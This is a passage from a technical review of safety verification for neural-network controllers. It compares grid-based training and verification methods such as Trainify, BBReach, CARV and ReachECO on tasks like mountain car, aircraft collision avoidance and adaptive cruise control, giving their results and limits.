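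Finer cells don't always make the graph larger. The third grid has ten times as many cells as the second, but the search reached fewer of them, probably because less rounding meant fewer spurious arrows. The difference could also come from the controllers, since Jin and colleagues trained a new one for each grid.

They describe the unfinished searches as partial verification. A longer cart-pole search had found no violation after 10 million cells and about four hours, and a search on a platoon of four cars had found none after six hours. The search goes through cells in order of how many steps it takes to reach them, so it proves safety only for the steps it has fully covered, and cells reached later could be unsafe.

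The mountain car search did finish, after reaching 1.3 million cells in 19 minutes. This was a tiny part of the grid, which had about 25 billion cells, each 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 in velocity. With cells this small, the network receives almost the exact state, so it isn't surprising that the controller eventually earned as much reward as one trained without a grid. Allowing for errors of 0.0001 in the position tripled both the number of cells reached and the search time.

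### Splitting the cells that fail

Trainify sets the granularity automatically. It starts with a coarse grid, trains the network for a while, and runs the model checker. If a property fails, Trainify splits the cells where the model checker found the failure and resumes training on the finer grid. This repeats until every property passes. Because the cells end up with different sizes, Trainify stores them in a search tree to quickly find the cell for a given state.

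The method adapts *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, an established technique for verifying software and hardware. Normally, the system is fixed, and the verifier checks whether the real system can follow each counterexample path found in the abstract graph. If it can, the property is false. If it can't, the counterexample came from the abstraction, and the verifier refines the abstraction to exclude it.

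Trainify does not test whether a failure is real, because the counterexample is a cell and it is hard to tell which starting state, if any, leads to a bad state inside it. Jin and colleagues instead split every failing cell. They accept that this takes more rounds of training and verification, but say that the finer grid also improves performance. Splitting can help with a real failure too, since the network can then choose different actions for the two halves.

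However, the model checker influences training only through the grid. The loss doesn't penalize certified violations, and it penalizes real ones only if the reward does. Retraining also changes the actions in cells that already passed, so those cells may fail in the next round, and the loop is not guaranteed to end.

Halving a cell in every dimension would produce 2ⁿ new cells for n state variables. To limit this, Trainify splits only along the variables that appear in the property. The hilltop property involves only position, so the paper's example splits the cell from the calculation above at p = 0.1. But each half is still its own successor, and further splits in position wouldn't change that. States with zero velocity don't move, and the fastest states keep a positive velocity, so the box around the next states always overlaps the original cell. Another action of this size wouldn't help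 either. Halving the velocity range five times would remove the loop, but Trainify never splits velocity for this property. The mountain car did pass in the experiments, presumably because its starting grid was finer than the one in the example.

### Trainify against conventional training

Jin and colleagues trained two controllers for each network size on six tasks, one with Trainify and one with the same algorithm without a grid. Their model checker can't handle the controllers trained without a grid, so they used Verisig 2.0 for those and also ran simulations. B2 is a two-variable test system like B1.

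| Task | Checks | Proved, Trainify | Conventional: proved / unknown / unsupported | Violations in simulation, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 4 | 4 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 |
| Cart-pole | 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 12 |
| B1 | 4 | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 4 | 4 | 0 / 2 / 2 | 27 and 23 |
| Tora | 2 | 2 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

Trainify's controllers passed all 16 checks and had no violations in simulation. Conventionally trained controllers passed 8, but none of the other 8 checks shows a safe controller failing because of verification error. In both unknown cases, the controller missed its target in simulation, so no sound verifier could have passed it. The other six checks involved properties that Verisig doesn't support, and one of those controllers also had real violations. The table therefore shows that Trainify's controllers were more reliable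 and that its model checker accepts more kinds of property, but it provides little evidence about verification error.

Training on the grid hardly reduced reward. Over ten pairs of controllers, Trainify's average reward was higher in four, equal in four and lower in two. Both lower results were on B2, where Trainify scored −29 against −26 and −27 against −24. When Jin and colleagues added random noise to the observations, the rewards of Trainify's controllers fell more slowly as the noise grew, because a slightly wrong reading is often in the same cell as the correct one. Coarser grids were more robust. But even a tiny error near a cell's edge can change the action abruptly.

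Trainify's verification time depends on the grid and hardly at all on the network. For the mountain car's hilltop property, it rose only from 27 to 29 seconds when the two hidden layers grew from 16 to 200 neurons each, while Verisig's rose from 46 seconds to over an hour. Trainify was slower than Verisig on the smaller B1 network, taking 89 seconds against 5 for the same kind of property. On the cart-pole, it took 54 minutes. Training with the grid took up to about twice as long as training without it. These times are all averages per round, and the paper doesn't give the number of rounds, so the total time is unknown.

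A later comparison was less favourable to Trainify. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) compared Trainify on the same six tasks with their own system, Reintrainer, which changes the reward according to how badly a property fails. Trainify's controllers and conventional controllers failed verification in the same four of seven cases. On the pendulum, Trainify's average reward was −329, against −143 for conventional training.

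This isn't a direct replication, because some of the properties were different. Several restrict the controller's actions, such as a rule that the car must not accelerate left when it is moving right at high speed through the bottom of the valley. Splitting cells can't make the controller learn such a rule if the reward doesn't favour it, and Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation for Trainify's failures. Their results also cast doubt on the original baseline. With Trainify's own settings for B2, their conventional controller provably reached the target, so the 27 misses in the original study may have come from an unlucky training run.

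### Cutting sets along the grid lines

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, a group that overlaps with Trainify's, moved the grid into the network. They add an *abstraction layer* after the input, with two neurons for each state variable. For a variable x whose range starts at L, with cells of width d, these neurons compute

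lower end = L + d·⌊(x − L)/d⌋

upper end = L + d·⌊(x − L)/d⌋ + d

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With L = 0 and d = 0.1, an input of 0.35 becomes 0.3 and 0.4. The layer's weights are fixed, so any standard algorithm can train the rest of the network. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which doesn't matter here because nothing before the layer needs training. It would matter for a method like DiffReach, which has to pass gradients back through the controller's input to earlier time steps.

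Their verifier, BBReach, computes reachable sets instead of a graph. At each step, it does the following:

1. It cuts each box along the grid lines, so that every piece lies in one cell.
2. It runs the network once per piece to get the action.
3. It encloses the next states of each piece, using a Taylor model of the differential equation with that action held constant.
4. It merges neighbouring boxes that nearly line up.

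For example, suppose the dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = u, and one abstract state covers x₁ from 0.15 to 0.2 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.3. If the controller applies u = 0.5 for 0.1 seconds, BBReach encloses the next states in a box with x₁ from 0.172 to 0.232 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.35.

BBReach carries this box forward unchanged, whereas Trainify would expand it to whole cells. In the one-dimensional example, the tightest bound available from Trainify's graph keeps the state within 0.1 of zero. Cutting along the grid line gives a bound of 0.05 after the first step, which is exact. Merging boxes adds some error back, but it kept their number small in the experiments, where it otherwise grew rapidly.

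### Tighter sets on some tasks

Tian and colleagues tested seven tasks with up to six state variables, each with four networks. In each task, the system had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. They compared BBReach on grid controllers with Verisig 2.0 and Polar on conventional controllers of the same size. BBReach verified all 28 of its controllers, and Polar verified 24 of its 28. Verisig doesn't support ReLUs, so it could handle only 14 controllers, of which it verified 11. The table gives times in seconds on one processor core for some of the networks that Verisig supports.

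| Task and hidden layers | Grid controller, BBReach | Conventional, Polar | Conventional, Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, 2 × 20 neurons | 46 | 17 | 45 |
| B2, 3 × 100 | 11 | no proof | no proof |
| B5, 4 × 200 | 8 | 157 | 1,443 |
| Tora, 3 × 20 | 133 | 45 | 69 |
| Tora, 4 × 100 | 112 | no proof | no proof |
| Cruise control, 4 × 100 | 15 | 677 | 2,617 |

Of the 24 cases where Polar succeeded, BBReach was faster in 17 and slower in 7. Most of those 7 had small networks, and all were on B1, B2 and Tora, where Tian and colleagues had chosen finer grids. With 20 cores, BBReach was up to 182 times as fast as Polar, which can use only one core.

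On B2, the conventional controller seemed to meet the requirement in simulation, but neither Polar nor Verisig could prove it. Trainify's comparison lacked such a case. In an example on B2, Polar's approximation of the network had an error of up to 4.47 either way by the fourth step, compared with 0.46 for the dynamics. Using a constant action in each cell removes the network error.

The advantage in tightness doesn't extend to every task. On B3, B4, B5 and cruise control, all three tools computed sets that were almost indistinguishable from the simulated runs. Tian and colleagues had started conventional training from small weights, which helped keep the sets tight. When they used larger ones, Verisig's sets became much looser on most tasks. So starting from smaller weights can reduce verification error without any abstract training.

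The abstraction layer had little effect on learning. Over five training runs per task, the reward curves were nearly the same with and without it. The layer added 1 to 8 seconds to training times of 3 to 50 seconds.

These results don't show whether the network has to be trained on the grid. A conventional controller could receive the centre of the current cell instead of the exact state. It would then also apply one action per cell, and BBReach could verify it. Neither group reports trying this. If it worked as well, the benefit would come from using a grid at run time, and training on the grid would only help the network adapt to the coarser input.

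### Constant actions and high dimensions

A constant action can't bring the states within a cell closer together. In the one-dimensional example it only shifts them, while u = −x brings them all to zero. If the system is unstable, such as x′ = 1.1x + u, a set inside one cell grows by 10% per step whatever the action is. The set can shrink only after it crosses a grid line and its parts get different actions. Grids are therefore poorly suited to proving convergence to a single point, but the tasks here only require the system to reach a region or stay in one.

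Narrower cells reduce the problem, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, a grid has 10,000 cells for two variables, a trillion for six, and 10²⁴ for the 12 variables of a full quadrotor model. The abstraction layer can compute the current cell directly, so the controller doesn't have to store the grid. But a verifier has to process every cell that the reachable set touches. A box that crosses one grid line in each dimension is split into 4 pieces with two variables and 4,096 with twelve.

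Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes could grow exponentially in the worst case. BBReach mostly avoided this because the sets were small. On five of the seven tasks, the starting set was no wider than a single cell in any dimension.

Good control doesn't seem to require a fine grid or few dimensions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses piecewise-constant controllers that perform about as well as conventional networks on tasks such as Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. It also repairs unsafe behaviour with exact local changes, but verifying such a controller in many dimensions is a separate problem.

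One way to use fewer cells is to put a simple linear controller in each. Tian and colleagues also used their training method to produce piecewise-linear controllers, and suggest combining these with coarser grids. In the one-dimensional example, a single cell with u = −x would be enough, though the verifier would again have to track how the action depends on the state.

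## Keeping the trained controller and refining the check or repairing failures

All the methods so far change how the controller is trained. The alternative is to train on concrete states as usual and deal with a failed proof afterwards. If verification error caused the failure, a finer analysis may be enough, with no change to the controller. If some actions really are unsafe, changing only those may be enough.

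There is a good case for keeping the trained controller. A finer analysis does not reduce the controller's reward, whereas abstract training reduced it considerably in lane following. Finer analysis also adds computation only where the proof fails, while abstract training computes bounds at every update, even for states that were never in doubt. Retraining, as in Trainify's loop, changes the whole network, so it can break behaviour that was already correct.

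### Recomputing only the sets that touch an obstacle

An over-approximation does no harm if nothing unsafe is nearby. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) uses this in a method called CARV, which computes reachable boxes one step at a time. This is fast but causes the wrapping effect. When a box touches an obstacle, CARV goes back several steps and recomputes the box from there in a single calculation, without boxes in between. If the tighter box avoids the obstacle, CARV resumes the fast calculation.

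Their main test is a ground robot that has to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps. Its network learned by imitating a conventional controller, and the training used no sets.

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split the starting set into 648 equal pieces | 540 s | proved |
| Bound all steps together | stopped after 390 s | out of memory |
| Bound ten steps together on a fixed schedule | 9.7 s | not proved |
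| CARV | 9.3 s | proved |

CARV needed no refinement until step 35, when a box touched the second obstacle. The controller turned out to be safe, so that contact was entirely due to verification error. Abstract training is meant for this case, but here a better check solved it in seconds. CARV still succeeded when the obstacles' radii grew by 0.29, close to the limit of 0.33 for any method that uses boxes, while splitting the starting set stopped working at 0.11.

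*Closing the Loop* (2026) combines this idea with branch and bound. Its method, CLIPPER, can split the reachable set at later steps as well as at the start, then bound each piece separately over the remaining steps. But splitting doesn't always fix a loose analysis, and it failed to in some of Shen and Chou's long quadrotor runs.

### Splitting cells in an aircraft collision avoidance system

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of a collision instead of checking whether one is possible. The networks advise an aircraft to climb or descend, and are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. A collision here means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The aircraft's response is random, and after most advisories it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the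 time.

The method divides the states into cells and computes an upper bound on the collision probability for each. Two simplifications make the bound too high. If a cell contains states with different advisories, the method assumes the worst advisory throughout. If the next states overlap several cells, it assumes the aircraft ends up in the worst one, so if those cells have probabilities from 0.03 to 0.13, it uses 0.13.

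Katz and colleagues therefore split cells in two stages. Before computing any probabilities, they split cells where a network verifier finds more than one possible advisory. During the computation, they split cells whose possible next cells differ in probability by more than a threshold. The table shows a simplified version in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. The bound applies 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally.

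| Where cells are split | Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories differ | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where next cells differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Also where next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also where next cells differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the advisories' probabilities differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

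The networks are the same in every row, so the whole drop from 1.0 to 0.0268 is a reduction in verification error. A uniform grid of the smallest size would have needed 236 million cells. Returns diminish quickly, though, and the last row took four times as long as the one before for a small improvement.

When the other aircraft's vertical speed could vary, the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. Part of that bound is real risk, because the model includes wrong responses. The networks have only four inputs, and more inputs could require far more cells.

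### When the finer check finds real collisions

Refining the check can't prove an unsafe controller safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that networks giving turn advisories to unmanned aircraft were safe. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the existing networks, so each grid cell had one advisory. Their analysis started from collisions and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only states where the rounded networks would give the advisory that leads towards the collision.

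If the analysis reaches a valid starting state, Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, Bak and Tran refine the grid and try again. They prove that repeating this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

It found real collisions within about a minute. In one, the networks turned one aircraft back into the other's path. Simulation could easily have missed some of these collisions, because when the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained none.

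Bak and Tran did get a proof when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and holds only for the rounded system. This partly answers a question that Trainify and BBReach left open, because these networks were not trained on the grid and rounding at run time alone made them verifiable.

### Checking a robot's actions after training

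*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a wheeled robot on concrete states to cross an arena with eight obstacles. Its method, VIA, counts the steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle and limits the average count in the worst 10% of runs.

After training the controller, He and colleagues use the verifier POLAR to bound the robot's speed and turning rate at each state from recorded runs, allowing every input to be off by 0.01. They then simulate nine actions from this range, namely its corners, edge midpoints and centre. The state passes if none of the nine causes a collision before the next control step.

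With VIA, 99.1% of the states passed, and the robot reached its goal in 98.3% of runs. But the pass rate is a poor guide to the safety of a whole run. TD3, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, had the highest pass rate of any baseline, 98.4%, but crashed in 15% of runs. The reported checking times suggest that a run has about 90 states, so a pass rate of 99.1% leaves nearly one failing state per run on average. On a physical robot, VIA's pass rate was 99.2%, but 8% of runs ended in a collision.

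The proof covers only the range of actions. The collision check samples that range, extends one control step ahead, and includes only states visited in the recorded runs. He et al. acknowledge that this does not prove closed-loop safety.

They also kept the hidden layers to 26 neurons so that POLAR could analyse the network. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of analysis at hundreds of neurons. For planners with millions of neurons, it verifies only a small controller that follows the planned path.

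### Repairing a controller without breaking it

When some actions really are unsafe, training further on the failures can make the controller unsafe from other starting states, because all starting states share the same weights. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, divide the starting set into regions and protect those that already pass verification. They then repair the failing regions one by one by trying random changes to the weights. The protected regions still passed afterwards, and the method repaired 81.4% of the failing part of the starting set for an underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for the mountain car.

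Repair by counterexamples is also not guaranteed to finish in general. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that it finishes for some simpler models and that it can fail to finish in a more general setting. They leave the question open for neural networks.

ReachECO, which Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues present in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoids both problems by using controllers that take a single action in each grid cell. The controllers are built from small lookup tables, and training them with gradient descent produces an exact digital circuit. Changing the action in one cell does not affect any other cell.

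The repair works as follows:

1. Compute reachable boxes forwards, as BBReach does, until the action in some box could lead to an unsafe state.
2. Look for another action that is safe for that step.
3. If there is none, it is already too late to intervene. Go back to the box one step earlier and look for an action that leaves a safe reply in every box it can lead to. Keep going back, and looking one step further ahead each time, until a safe continuation turns up.
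4. Give all the safe continuations to a constraint solver, which picks one action per cell and tries to stay close to the original controller.
5. Patch the changed cells and resume the forward analysis from the earliest step affected.

Suppose a car is 12.8 metres behind another and closing at 50 metres per second. It can change its acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and full braking slows it by 100 metres per second squared, an unrealistically high figure taken from Kresse and colleagues' model. If it doesn't brake, the gap shrinks to 7.8 and then 2.8 metres, and the cars collide during the next step. Stopping takes 50²/(2 · 100) = 12.5 metres, so braking at 7.8 or 2.8 metres is too late. ReachECO therefore has to go back to 12.8 metres, where full braking stops the car with 0.3 metres to spare.

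ReachECO can also record regions where a collision is unavoidable. Later searches then reject any action that could lead into them, without looking ahead to the collision.

### What the guarantees assume

Kresse and colleagues prove three results:

- **Soundness:** if ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe for the whole horizon, or forever if the reachable sets stop growing. This assumes that the boxes contain every state the system can reach, including between control steps.
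- **Termination:** the procedure always ends if the cells, actions and horizon are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. Each repair adds a constraint that the current controller breaks, and there are only finitely many controllers to rule out.
- **Relative completeness:** if some controller on the same grid would pass the same analysis, and the search tries that controller's actions, ReachECO finds a certified controller.

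The last result doesn't cover safe repairs that the verifier is too imprecise to confirm. ReachECO may then return "unknown" even though a safe controller exists. Trying every action usually takes too much computation, so in practice the guarantee covers only the actions the user chooses to search.

### Repairs on three systems

In adaptive cruise control (ACC), the car must not hit the one in front. In Docking2D, a spacecraft takes more than 850 steps to approach a dock and must keep to a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. In Car2D, a car steers around two obstacles. The ACC row gives averages over five controllers and uses the exact region where a collision is unavoidable, which is known for this system.

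| Controller | Safe in simulation before repair | Cells changed | Repair and verification time | Reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 75% | 91 | 2 s | 2,434 / 3,861 |
| Docking2D, first | 100% | 5 | 15 min | 3.066 / 3.066 |
| Docking2D, second | 100% | 0 | 23 min | 2.994 / 2.994 |
| Docking2D, third | 76% | 3,309 | 65 min | 3.003 / 3.060 |
| Car2D | 100% | 39 | 42 s | not reported |

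All the controllers passed verification after repair. Those with real failures also earned more reward afterwards, partly because the ACC controllers no longer received a large penalty for collisions. Even the 3,309 cells changed in the third docking controller were less than 0.001% of its grid.

The first docking controller and the Car2D controller had no failures in simulation but still needed changes. Kresse and colleagues point out that the Car2D repairs may have fixed rare failures or only made the controller pass an imprecise verifier. If verification error was the reason for the docking repair, the resulting conservatism barely affected the reward, which stayed the same to three decimal places.

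On ACC, Kresse and colleagues also retrained the same controllers on the states that failed and 100,000 safe examples meant to preserve their behaviour. This also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO. When they instead fine-tuned a conventional network with a reward for keeping its distance, none of the five runs produced a controller that was safe in every simulation. They didn't test abstract training, so it is unknown whether it would have preserved more of the original behaviour.

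The two-second repair depended on knowing in advance where a collision is unavoidable. In a smaller version of ACC, repair took 3 seconds with this knowledge, 29 seconds when ReachECO had to find these regions during repair, and 163 seconds when it didn't record them. In the full version, searching 11 possible actions without this knowledge was infeasible because it meant looking at least 11 steps ahead. Repair took 19 seconds when the search was restricted to full braking.

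### Repeated checks and unsuitable controllers

Refinement has to be repeated for every new specification. If an obstacle moves, CARV has to run again, and it took 9.3 seconds to check only 10.4 seconds of the ground robot's driving. A controller trained to have small reachable sets may stay easy to check when the obstacles change, which is why Chaudhury and colleagues wanted one for use during operation. Training with CT-BaB could also shorten each later verification, though its shorter times depend partly on boxes stored for one property. VEL and ReachECO lack this advantage, because VEL trains against a single specification and ReachECO's patches are specific to one unsafe set.

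Local repair is also much harder without cells. Kresse and colleagues tried local patches that changed a conventional ReLU network's action in only 1.2% of states for ACC, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so there was no proof. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) can correct a counterexample while keeping earlier safety guarantees, but it needs another special architecture, the two-level lattice network.

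Using cells also brings back the difficulty of handling high-dimensional systems. None of ReachECO's test systems has more than four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to higher dimensions the most important challenge ahead.
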